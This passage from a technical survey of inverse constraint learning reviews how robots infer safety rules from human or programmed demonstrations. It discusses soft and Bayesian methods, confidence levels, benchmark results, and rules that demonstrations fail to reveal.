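These tests gave ILCL the features it needed, including the distances to the coloured regions. The agent in the coloured workspace has no momentum to carry it into a region, so its tube adds almost nothing to the failure set. The result therefore doesn't show whether a learned formula for a heavier vehicle would describe the obstacle or the stopping distance.

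### Does the learner need the rule itself?

Kim and colleagues think safe performance matters more than exact recovery. They point out that it is impossible to tell from demonstrations which of two constraints the expert followed if the two differ only in states the expert never visits. They add that Chou and colleagues' theory can't handle suboptimal experts because it focuses on recovery, whereas a guarantee of safe performance can cover them.

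Lemma 4.1 is an extreme example of this argument, since the failure set and its tube differ only in states that no competent expert visits. The lemma doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' result on exact recovery, because that result doesn't apply to hard constraints.

Zhang and colleagues treat recovery as a goal in its own right, and criticise earlier neural-network methods for offering few guarantees of it. Their maze experiments measured both recovery and safety, which makes it possible to compare the two. The overlap below is between the learned and true obstacles. The other columns give the share of time steps spent inside a true obstacle when the planner used the learned constraint or the true one:

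| Maze | Overlap | Violations, learned constraint | Violations, true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.590 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Zigzag | 0.698 | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Wide | 0.724 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.815 | 8.0% | 0% |

The maze with the least accurate constraint had the fewest violations. If we subtract the violations that occurred even with the true constraint, the remaining violations increase with accuracy across the four mazes. The mazes differ in shape and there are only four, so accuracy is unlikely to have caused the violations. Within each maze, Zhang and colleagues' method was more accurate and safer than ICSDICE. Still, a planner can do well with an inaccurate constraint if the errors are in places it doesn't go.

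That supports Kim and colleagues as long as the robot and its tasks stay much the same. New brakes can change where the errors matter, and a record of safe performance with the old brakes won't show where that is. Anyone who wants to check a constraint before using it also needs something closer to the rule. Cho and colleagues say they learn formulas because formulas are easy to interpret and transfer.

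Exact recovery is possible when the learner knows enough about the demonstrator. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that carry something together when only one of them knows where an obstacle is. That robot uses a safety filter based on a barrier function. The other robot knows how the filter works, what its partner would have done without the filter, and the obstacle's shape and size, so only the obstacle's position is unknown.

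Suppose the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 metre, and let $h$ be the squared distance from its centre minus 1. The filter lets $h$ fall by at most half in each step. A robot 3 metres from the centre has $h=8$ and wants to move 1 metre closer, which would reduce $h$ to 3. The filter stops it at $h=4$, so it moves only 0.76 metres. The observer can infer which way the obstacle lies from the direction of the correction. The robot's positions before and after the step give a quadratic equation for its starting distance from the centre. Only one solution, 3 metres, has the robot starting outside the obstacle.

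This method finds the obstacle instead of the tube because the observer can account for its partner's dynamics and filter, and because it considers only circles of a known size. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles. It found 90% of them, with an average position error of 0.001 and no false detections. They also ran it on two four-legged robots joined by a rope, and the front robot inferred the obstacles from the rear robot's corrections before reaching them.

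The discovery rate fell to 19% when the barrier function was replaced with a simpler filter that reacted only at the obstacle's edge. With this filter, the robot that had information about the obstacle often changed course only after its partner had hit the obstacle.

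## How well do the methods cope with chance, mistakes and real human data?

Suppose 999 of 1,000 people reach the goal by the upper bridge, and one, who isn't paying attention, reaches it by the lower bridge. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is zero for any constraint set that forbids a demonstration, so the learner has to drop the ban on the lower bridge despite the other 999 walks. The problem didn't arise with their 16 walking volunteers, but it would in most large collections of human behaviour, which contain slips, sensor errors and people who ignore rules.

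### A limit on the average

One solution is to apply the rule to the demonstrators' average rather than to each demonstration. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 3-unit energy limit. If this limit is a soft constraint, a single trajectory that uses 4 units doesn't disprove it.

The learner knows the reward $r$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, and looks for a cost function $c$. It keeps a list $\Pi$ of all the policies it has trained and alternates between two steps:

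$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\varepsilon,$$

$$c^*=\arg\max_{c}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,J(\pi,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c)\le\varepsilon .$$

The first step finds the highest-reward policy that the current cost function allows and adds it to the list. The second step changes the cost function so that the lowest cost of any policy on the list is as high as possible, while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget.

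Suppose the budget is 0.05 and, in one of 20 recorded walks, the walker crosses the lower bridge. If a crossing costs 1, the average cost is 0.05, so the learner can keep the rule against crossing. If four of the 20 walkers cross, the learner has to lower the cost of a crossing to 0.25. With that cost and budget, an agent may cross in one run out of five, just as the walkers did. The learner cannot tell a mistake from a risk that people accept, so it lets the agent repeat the demonstrators' mistakes at the same rate.

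Gaurav and colleagues prove that the two steps eventually produce a policy that behaves like the expert. The proof assumes that rewards aren't negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns exactly the expert's average reward. It relies on the fact that the learner could always choose this cost function:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\varepsilon\,\frac{r(s,a)}{J(\pi_E,r)} .$$

This is the reward, rescaled so that the expert uses up the whole budget. Any policy that earns more than the expert goes over the budget, so the rule is never to do better than the expert. In the earlier example with a shortcut worth 10 and a detour worth 9, it forbids the shortcut, but it would also forbid a new safe path worth 9.4. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner will copy the expert's behaviour, but not that it will find the expert's rule. Gaurav and colleagues say that their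 method isn't guaranteed to recover the true constraint.

The tested version also loses the guarantee about behaviour. It replaces the minimum over the list with a weighted mixture of the policies, which is easier to optimise. It also gives less weight to practice runs that resemble the expert's, because otherwise the learner would both raise and lower the cost of the same steps. This reweighting made only a minor difference.

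### Does it find the rule?

In simulations, where the researchers knew the true constraint, they measured the mean squared error of the learned one. Both constraints range from 0 to 1, so a perfect learner would score zero. The results are averages over five seeds:

| Environment | GAIL baseline | Anwar and colleagues' method | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
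| Pole on a cart, keep right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole on a cart, stay near the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The new method had the smallest error in every environment, though Gaurav and colleagues say the older one may have needed more tuning for some of them. The learners also had some help, because the constraint network for the two robots received only the robot's position, the one variable the rule depended on.

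On HalfCheetah, the older method's constraint had seven times the error of Gaurav and colleagues' constraint, but its policy was closer on average to the expert's behaviour. Both policies varied a lot between random seeds. Gaurav and colleagues attribute their policy's greater distance from the expert to the algorithm that trained it, and expect that a better algorithm would make good use of their more accurate constraint.

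They also tested the method with random slips on grid A. The error fell from 0.08 without slips to 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped, then rose to 0.03 at 30% and 0.08 at 50%. In their explanation, a few slips take the agents to more of the grid, which gives the learner more to compare, but many slips make the demonstrations unreliable. However, the learned policy's behaviour moved further from the expert's with each increase in the slip rate.

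### Drivers on German motorways

Gaurav and colleagues also used real driving data, taking about 100 trajectories from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They tried to learn how the minimum permitted gap to the car in front depends on speed. With all three methods, the learned minimum gap grew with speed. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it was roughly 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the two cars for each method. At 40 metres per second, it was 125 to 150 metres for the soft-constraint method and 160 to 180 metres for the other two.

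It's encouraging that the required gap grows with speed, since the researchers didn't specify that it should. But they had chosen speed and distance as the constraint's only inputs, so the method didn't have to identify which features mattered. There is also no true constraint to compare the numbers with. Gaurav and colleagues judged the methods by whether they gave high costs to situations the recorded drivers had been in. All three did so to some extent, and theirs did so least. A stronger test would have been to count how often drivers whose recordings weren't used in training broke the learned rule.

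The second set of recordings, ExiD, supplied about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. The learner could restrict the car's sideways speed according to its distance from the target lane. It learned that a car far from the lane must move towards it, while a car close to it may move either way. The GAIL baseline forbade some of what the drivers did, and Anwar and colleagues' method found no reasonable constraint. The learned rule is sensible, but it is closer to a description of changing lanes than to a safety requirement, because a driver who wants to reach the left lane would gain nothing by steering right even without the rule.

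### A probability for each rule

A learner can also consider several explanations and give each one a probability. This helps with mistakes only if breaking a rule is treated as unlikely rather than impossible. Suppose a shortcut earns one point more than a detour, and the learner considers two explanations. Either there is no rule, or there is a rule against the shortcut and breaking it feels like losing four points. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta=1$, a person takes the detour 27% of the time without the rule and 95% of the time with it.

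By Bayes' rule, each detour multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by about 3.5, and each shortcut divides them by about 15. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the learner's beliefs develop like this:

| Demonstrations | Strict likelihood | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 detours | Rule possible | 93% |
| 2 detours, 1 shortcut | Rule impossible | 45% |
| 4 detours, 1 shortcut | Rule impossible | 91% |
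| 9 detours, 1 shortcut | Rule impossible | Over 99.9% |

A single shortcut is strong evidence against the rule, but a few more detours outweigh it.

Probabilities also help when the demonstrations fit more than one possible set of unsafe cells. On Chou and colleagues' grid with the U-shaped region, the last three possible sets differed in two cells, at least one of which had to be unsafe. If all three sets are equally likely, each cell is unsafe with probability two thirds. A robot with this information can avoid both cells or ask someone about them.

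*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced a method of this kind called BICRL. According to *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley thesis that includes the work, BICRL can learn from imperfect demonstrations, fragments of trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs. It produced more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. For larger problems, a second version infers constraints separately in each part of the environment and combines them.

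The probabilities can only be as accurate as the model behind them. In the example, the learner treats each walk as independent evidence, so if nine people take the detour only because they are following the first, it will count one person's choice ten times.

### Sorting good runs from bad ones

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses rule-breaking demonstrations rather than merely tolerating them. A person sorts recorded runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the learner looks for penalties under which every run in a better group scores higher than every run in a worse one. Three groups of 60 runs give 10,800 comparisons without anyone having to compare two runs directly.

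The usual formula for such comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one run to another depends on the difference in their rewards. This model only captures which run is better, and hitting a pedestrian is much worse than hitting a branch. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin $m$ from the better run:

$$P(\xi_i\succ\xi_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar r_j}} ,$$

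where $\bar r_i$ is the average reward per step of run $\xi_i$, including any penalties. With $\beta=1$ and a difference of 3 between the two averages, the model without a margin is 95% sure of the ranking. With a margin of 2.9, it is only 52% sure. To explain the ranking equally well, the learner has to make the difference larger, which it can do by raising the penalty on whatever the worse run did.

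The learner searches for penalties by making small random changes, such as switching a constraint on or off or altering the size of a penalty. It keeps any change that explains the rankings better, and occasionally one that explains them worse, so that it explores a range of plausible answers. It doesn't need to train a new policy for each candidate, which saves a lot of time.

The researchers compared their method with Gaurav and colleagues' on two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. The limit, where the forbidden region began, was at position 8 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant. The new method was typically off by about 0.3 for HalfCheetah and 0.4 for Ant. Gaurav and colleagues' method was off by about 8 and 10, because it put the limit close to where the robots started, and it took six to seven times as long.

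The comparison is weak evidence about which method learns better from the same data. Papadimitriou and Brown gave their method 100 good runs and 100 runs labelled as bad. They gave the other method 200 runs that were all supposed to be good, although some broke the rule. Knowing which runs are bad is a large advantage. The experiments also involved no human judgement. Trained programs produced all the runs, and the tests with margins used the true rewards to determine how much worse one group was.

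This approach suits cases where people can recognise a bad run but find it hard to write down exactly where the limit is. But it needs recordings of bad runs and a judge who can see that they are bad. If the replay came from the simulator without a lion, a judge who didn't know about the lion would put the walk over the lower bridge in the good group.

### Asking for 90% confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that, unlike these, lets the user choose a confidence level $\lambda$. The learner then tries to return a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

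They explain the idea with the share of people who would judge a trajectory to be safe. The learner doesn't know this share, so it represents its uncertainty with a *beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. It then uses a cautious estimate of the share, chosen so that the true share is at least that large with probability $\lambda$. Suppose the evidence amounts to $n$ people who all called the trajectory safe. Starting from no opinion about the share, the cautious estimate is

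$$(1-\lambda)^{1/(n+1)} .$$

| Evidence | Estimate at 70% confidence | Estimate at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 safe judgements | 79% | 63% |
| 9 safe judgements | 89% | 79% |
| 99 safe judgements | 99% | 98% |

A user who demands more confidence gets a stricter constraint, and more evidence loosens it again. In the actual method, a neural network rather than a person compares the trajectory with each demonstration. It returns two numbers, which count as fractions of a "safe" and an "unsafe" judgement. Comparing every practice run with every demonstration makes the method slower than its predecessors.

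The user can also use this approach to check whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and the reward that the final policy should earn. With too few demonstrations, the constraint is so strict that no policy earns that reward, and the user needs to collect more. In a test on a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, raising the target reward from 1,000 to 2,000 points increased the number of demonstrations needed.

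However, failing to reach the target reward doesn't always mean that demonstrations are missing. If only the shortcut can earn that reward and it really is forbidden, the user could keep collecting demonstrations forever without reaching the target.

With confidence set to 70%, the policies broke the true rule in fewer than 30% of runs on four of five simulated robots. In tests with 150 demonstrations of the walking robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward. Subramanian and colleagues conclude from these results that the constraints have the confidence the user asked for.

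But confidence and violation rates measure different things. The confidence level is the probability that the learned limit is strict enough. Checking it would require learning the limit many times from fresh demonstrations and counting how often it was at least as strict as the true one. The violation rate is the share of runs that break the true rule. If a learned limit is slightly too loose and the most rewarding place is right at the edge, the agent may break the true rule in every run. The experiments show that raising the confidence setting makes the agent more cautious, but not that a limit learned at the 90% setting has a 90% chance of being strict enough.

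Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee zero violations and that it assumes the experts never make mistakes. So it can deal with too few demonstrations, but it doesn't address flawed ones.

### The 2022 benchmark

Most early papers used their own environments, which made their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of environments, with five simulated robots that have limits on their position, two motorway tasks and some small grids. The researchers added the hidden rules themselves, so they could check whether a policy broke them.

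They compared four methods. GACL turns the learned constraint into a penalty on the reward, much as the GAIL baseline does. BC2L trains an ordinary classifier to tell the expert's runs from the learner's. MECL is the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL, which was new, is the probabilistic method that Papadopoulos and Vouros later compared with SafeQIL. The table gives the share of test runs that broke the true rule:

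| Environment | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, minimum gap | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method did best on every task. The pendulum task was hard because reward was highest to the left of position −0.01 but the pendulum wasn't allowed beyond −0.015, so the learner had to find a strip only 0.005 wide. On the motorway, GACL had the fewest violations but by far the lowest reward, and its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did.

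On the grids, most learners behaved much like the expert, but the constraints they learned were usually too large. Two methods had a term in their objective to prevent this, but it had only a limited effect.

### Broken rules and noisy robots

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on flawed demonstrations by making the expert take random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its runs contained a violation. On HalfCheetah, as the expert's violations increased, the learners committed more violations and earned lower rewards. GACL and BC2L declined most. MECL was the most robust, but it also got much worse at 80%.

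MECL is derived from a likelihood that a single violation can reduce to zero, but it tolerates violations, probably because of its neural network. The network's ratings never reach exactly zero, so a demonstration that breaks a rule lowers the likelihood without making it zero. Training then pushes the learner towards breaking the rule about as often as the expert does, which resembles a soft constraint.

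They also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally coped with noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01, but began to struggle at around 0.1. For MECL and BC2L, a moderate amount of noise reduced violations because it led to stricter constraints. This differs from Gaurav and colleagues' finding that a few slips made the constraint more accurate, since a constraint can prevent more violations just by forbidding more, without being more accurate.

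Later methods have improved on these figures. Subramanian and colleagues ran their method on all seven robot and motorway tasks, with a noise level of 0.2 for the robots. It generally had fewer violations and more reward than the four older methods, and most of the differences were statistically significant, but its violation rate on the pendulum remained high. Hugessen and colleagues achieved their improvements on the same five robots with a simpler version of IRL. The benchmark's results are therefore best read as a record of the field in 2022. However, robots using Zhang and colleagues' learned constraint were still crossing HalfCheetah's limit at −3 in October 2026, so that problem remains unsolved.

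### How human is the motorway data?

The benchmark's motorway tasks also use the HighD recordings, divided into 3,041 short scenarios. The surrounding cars follow their recorded paths, but the demonstrations come from a program the researchers trained to obey the hidden rule. They explain that they couldn't use the human drivers as experts because nobody knows which constraints those drivers followed.

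The hidden rules aren't typical of careful drivers either. One is a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and the other is a minimum gap of 20 metres, which is only two thirds of a second at the recordings' average speed. Liu and colleagues tried stricter speed limits, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster when the scenario began. They also considered a gap of 60 metres, which at the average speed matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, but even a program that knew this rule kept driving off the road to obey it. Subramanian and colleagues use the same tasks, so their motorway results don't show that a learner can recover a rule from human drivers. CoCoRL's results on a simulated crossroads don't show this either.

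The more recent tests described earlier added a little human data and a few physical robots. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people only in simulated tasks. The physical robots were the peg-fitting arm in *ILCL*, the small cars in *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* and Nguyen and colleagues' two four-legged robots. The cars learned from a controller and one four-legged robot learned from the other, not from people. None of these experiments involved agents built on language models.

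*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that even competent people often demonstrate inefficient routes because of the controls, a blocked view or limited precision. Suppose people steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time. Every recording will show the arm moving in steps, never along the shorter diagonal. A constraint learner whose model of the arm allows diagonal moves will infer that they are forbidden.

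Allowing for mistakes doesn't help here, because the people demonstrating didn't make any. Averaging over more people gives the same staircase, and a Bayesian learner that doesn't consider the joystick becomes surer of the false rule with every recording. The method in the 2025 paper has the opposite aim to constraint learning. It is meant to let the robot find better routes that the person couldn't demonstrate, and it does this more efficiently than standard imitation learning and IRL. But a robot that attributes every detour to the joystick's limitations will also cut across places that people were avoiding for a good reason.

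## When does obeying a requirement leave no trace in the demonstrations?

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood doesn't include the reason for a rule. To measure the evidence for a rule, the learner only needs to know how often an agent ignorant of it would have broken it. A rule against crossing a bridge therefore produces the same evidence whether people avoid the bridge because of a lion or a superstition, and the learner can infer the rule without knowing which. A rule that doesn't change what people would do anyway is a much bigger problem, because those who follow it behave just like people who have never heard of it.

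### What one demonstration is worth

Let $m$ again be the probability that an agent following the nominal model breaks a given constraint. Each demonstration that respects the constraint is $1/(1-m)$ times more likely with it than without, so after $N$ of them

$$\text{odds for the rule}=\text{starting odds}\times\frac{1}{(1-m)^{N}} .$$

Each demonstration adds $-\ln(1-m)$ nats of evidence. The table shows how many demonstrations it takes to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a rule is real, starting from even odds and from a 1% chance.

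| Chance that an ignorant agent breaks the rule | Nats per demonstration | Demonstrations needed from even odds | Demonstrations needed from a 1% chance | Passes a threshold of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 11 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.105 | 29 | 73 | Barely |
| 1% | 0.010 | 299 | 756 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 2,995 | 7,588 | No |
| 0 | 0 | Never | Never | No |

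Even odds are generous when a learner is checking every cell of a map, since most cells aren't forbidden.

The last column applies Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, which excludes every requirement with $m$ below about 0.095, however many demonstrations there are. A threshold on the total evidence would accept such requirements given enough demonstrations. But it would also accept false requirements caused by errors in the nominal model, because any route that people use slightly less than the model predicts would eventually look forbidden.

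### Moving the lion

In the two-bridge example with $\beta=1$, a walker who doesn't know about the lion takes the lower bridge 98.2% of the time. If the lion is on the lower bridge, a single walk over the upper bridge gives odds of about 56 to 1 that something forbids the lower one.

If the lion is on the upper bridge instead, everyone takes the lower one, but they would almost always have done so without the lion. The chance of their taking the upper bridge, $m$, would have been only 1.8%. Starting from even odds, the learner needs 166 walks to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the upper bridge is off limits. If the walkers are more careful ($\beta=2$), it needs almost 9,000. The lion is equally dangerous on either bridge, and the learner knows nothing about lions in either case.

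After ten walks over the lower bridge, the probability of a rule against the upper one has risen from 50% to 55%. A learner that tracks probabilities would show that the walks provided almost no evidence about such a rule. Scobee and Sastry's learner returns a single constraint set that omits the upper bridge, which looks exactly like a finding that the upper bridge is safe.

Methods based on optimality conditions have the same limitation. For example, a driver who keeps to 120 km/h by choice shows only that the limit is no lower. The counterfactuals that Zhang and colleagues generate don't help either, because they count only if they score higher than the expert. A walk over the upper bridge would therefore teach the learner nothing, even if it ended at the lion.

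### The diagonal nobody wanted

Scobee and Sastry's learner missed one such requirement in a nine-by-nine grid, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. For an agent going from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, that move leads away from the goal and off the bottom row, so the agent then has to go back right and down.

The learner had 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, so $m$ for this move must have been under about 9.5% when it stopped. If $m$ was 5%, the demonstrations favoured the ban by 169 to 1, and the learner missed it because the threshold discarded this evidence. If $m$ was 0.5%, they favoured it by less than 2 to 1, so the learner had little evidence of the ban to begin with.

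Missing the rule did no harm on that task. But suppose the same agent must go from the bottom-right corner to the top-left. If we ignore the other obstacles, the shortest route is eight diagonal moves up and to the left, and the agent would break the rule at every step.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build this kind of omission into their definition of a correct answer. They use the *advantage* of an action, which is the extra reward from taking it once and then behaving like the expert, compared with behaving like the expert throughout. An action with a positive advantage that the expert never takes must violate a constraint. They want the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert, so if an action the expert never takes has a zero or negative advantage, they call it *non-critical* and don't treat it as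 a violation.

In two of the four grids used to test the methods, the overlap between the learned and true constraints levelled off below a perfect score because some of the true constraints made no difference to the expert's best route. The learned policies still came to perform like policies trained with the true constraints, so someone who checked only their reward and safety on that task would not have noticed the missing constraints.

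### When the rule starts to bind

Kim and colleagues would say that a robot doesn't need a rule that no task gives it a reason to break. That is reasonable as long as the tasks stay the same, but less reassuring when some tasks are rare. If the lower bridge floods on one trip in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that 100 recorded trips include no flood. A robot that makes 20 trips a day will meet its first flood after about 50 days on average, and it will then take the upper bridge.

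Changing the agent can have the same effect as changing the task. Suppose the forbidden route is awkward for people, so that even without the rule they would take it on only one trip in a thousand. Three hundred recordings with no violations then give odds of only 1.35 to 1 for the rule, but a robot that finds the route easy might take it every time.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* aims to create this situation, with robots that find efficient solutions their demonstrators couldn't show. The paper recognises one difficulty, which is that demonstrations cover only part of the state space, so the robot has to work out where its reward estimates are still reliable. The robot's knowledge of what is forbidden has the same gaps.

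Learners that use neural networks can also miss a rule because they don't calculate $m$ from a complete list of routes. In Anwar and colleagues' method, the classifier learns to forbid only what turns up in the learner's practice runs. If a forbidden shortcut earns a high reward but is so hard to find that the training algorithm misses it, the effect is the same as if $m$ were zero. A better algorithm may find the shortcut later, when the constraint is already fixed. Zhang and colleagues' method generates shortcuts by adding noise to 24 steps of a demonstration, so it could also miss a route that takes a longer plan to reach.

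### Paying the expert to cross

If a rule leaves no trace because nobody was tempted to break it, one remedy is to create the temptation. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) show in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can be efficient. They split a person's reward into a known part for the task and an unknown part $\theta$, which includes the person's safety concerns and stays the same in every task. They assume that $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 in every state.

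In this construction, the learner designs tasks in which the person can either stay in a state $s$ or leave for a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a reward $R(s)$ for staying. Staying shows that $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. By adjusting $R(s)$, the learner halves the range of possible values for $\theta(s)$ with each task. Seven tasks are enough to find $\theta(s)$ to within 0.01. Because each task tests every state at once, the number of tasks doesn't grow with the size of the map.

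On the upper bridge, the learner would offer 0, then 0.5, then 0.75 and so on, and the expert would refuse every time. Seven refusals would show that the expert's penalty for being there is at least 0.98. The learner still couldn't distinguish a strict prohibition from a penalty of 1, because it assumes that no concern has a penalty above 1.

The learner can't always choose the tasks. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, the learner proposes a policy for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$. Amin and colleagues prove that with $d$ unknown numbers to learn, the learner makes at most

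$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes. For ten unknown numbers and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 1,065. They also show that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. The learner might handle 10,000 tasks without trouble and then make its first mistake when the lower bridge floods. That may be acceptable if a person checks the policy before anything moves and recognises the problem. Amin and colleagues write that if a policy is worse and the human doesn't notice, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake". This makes sense for matters of taste but not for safety, because a hazard such as a lion is dangerous even if the person checking the policy doesn't know about it.

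If the environment is fixed and every available policy spends the same amount of time in some state, then changing the rewards never shows what the person thinks of that state. For example, if a lion lives on an island with no bridge, every policy spends zero time near the lion. The learner can't find out whether the person has a rule about the lion until someone builds a bridge, which is also when the rule starts to matter.

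### Choosing where the demonstration starts and ends

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* needs less freedom, since the learner chooses only the start and goal. It gets information only from *tight* states, where the demonstrator was at the limit. It fits a *Gaussian process* to these states, which is a model that estimates the constraint at every point and how uncertain each estimate is.

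To plan the next request, the learner samples several possible constraints from this model and finds the point on each one's boundary where the model is most uncertain. It then looks for a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest permitted path should touch the boundary there. The right positions for the start and goal depend on whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards, so the learner requests one demonstration for each case.

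The researchers compared this with random sampling on simulated vehicles, and counted how many test points each learner wrongly classified as safe or unsafe. These are the errors implied by the accuracies they report:

| Test | Points tested | Errors, chosen tasks | Errors, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
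| Unicycle, third obstacle | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | 219 | 1,558 |

Most of the improvement came near the edges of the obstacles. Random sampling already classified at least 94% of the points correctly, so these tests mainly show that well-chosen tasks help locate an obstacle's edges more precisely. They are weaker evidence that such tasks can uncover a rule when earlier demonstrations contained no sign of it. Someone also has to tell the learner which quantities the constraint depends on, such as position, and it can't design a task to test a rule about any other quantity.

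The learner also has to pick a safe start and goal before it knows what is safe. In these experiments, it accepted most points if its model estimated at least a 55% chance that they were safe, and for some starting points 30% was enough. If it asks an expert to start on the lion's bridge, the only safeguard is the expert knowing enough to refuse.

### How much does exploration cost?

Yue, Li and Liu's paper gives sample bounds for a learner that explores the environment itself. In each state it visits, it sees where its action leads and what the expert would do there. Their first strategy, BEAR, heads for the places where the cost estimate is least certain. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most proportional to

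$$\frac{\sigma^{2}\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^{2}\,\epsilon^{2}},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\left(\frac{R_{\max}(3+\gamma)}{A_{\min}}+1-\gamma\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the predicted cost, and $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest reward and cost for one step. $A_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest advantage that isn't zero. (The formula applies when $\sigma$ is at least $\sqrt2\,C_{\max}$, which it usually is.)

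$A_{\min}$ connects this bound to the table at the start of the section. If obeying a rule barely reduces the expert's reward, $A_{\min}$ is small, and halving $A_{\min}$ roughly quadruples the bound. If obeying the rule doesn't reduce the reward at all, the forbidden action becomes non-critical and the learner stops looking for it. Even unlimited exploration would then leave the rule out, because the paper's definition of the correct answer doesn't include it.

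The bound is useless as a practical estimate. For a seven-by-seven grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, and $A_{\min}$ and $\epsilon$ both equal to 0.1, it comes to about 24 trillion samples.

The second strategy, PCSE, explores only with policies that might be the best, meaning those with high estimated reward and an estimated cost close to the budget. In the grids, it learned from fewer samples than BEAR and four standard strategies, including random exploration. It saves effort by ignoring places that don't matter for the present task, but a rule could start to bind there in the next task. Yue and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether their constraints transfer.

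### Asking instead of watching

The method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers a cost function from an evaluator's feedback on the learner's behavior rather than from expert demonstrations. The evaluator can object if the learner crosses the upper bridge, which experts avoid anyway because it earns less reward than the lower one. Feedback can therefore reveal rules that experts had no reason to break.

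But the learner has to break the rule before anyone can object. Suppose it shows the evaluator its ordinary runs, and 1% of them break the rule. To have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, it needs to show 299 runs. This matches the number in the table because both calculations find the smallest $N$ for which $(1-m)^N$ falls below 0.05. Feedback saves effort only if the learner picks out the doubtful cases and asks about those, for example with a single question such as "May I use the upper bridge?"

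The learner needs a measure of its uncertainty to choose its questions. Bayesian methods provide one, and the thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* lists active learning among the uses for their probabilities. The upper bridge, still at 55% after ten walks, would be an obvious thing to ask about. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* proposes giving practitioners a varied set of constraints that all explain the demonstrations, so they can pick the one that suits their purpose. Testing each candidate normally requires training a new policy under it, and the paper uses a generative model to avoid most of that work. The set adds no evidence about the lion, but someone who knows about the lion could choose a constraint that keeps the robot off the lion's bridge.

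The starting point of a correcting demonstration also matters. Amin and colleagues point out that a person who restarts the task may never reach the state where the learner went wrong, so they have the person take over from that state. For example, if the learner is already on the upper bridge, a new demonstration that crosses the lower one won't show it how to get off.

### Telling the learner what to suspect

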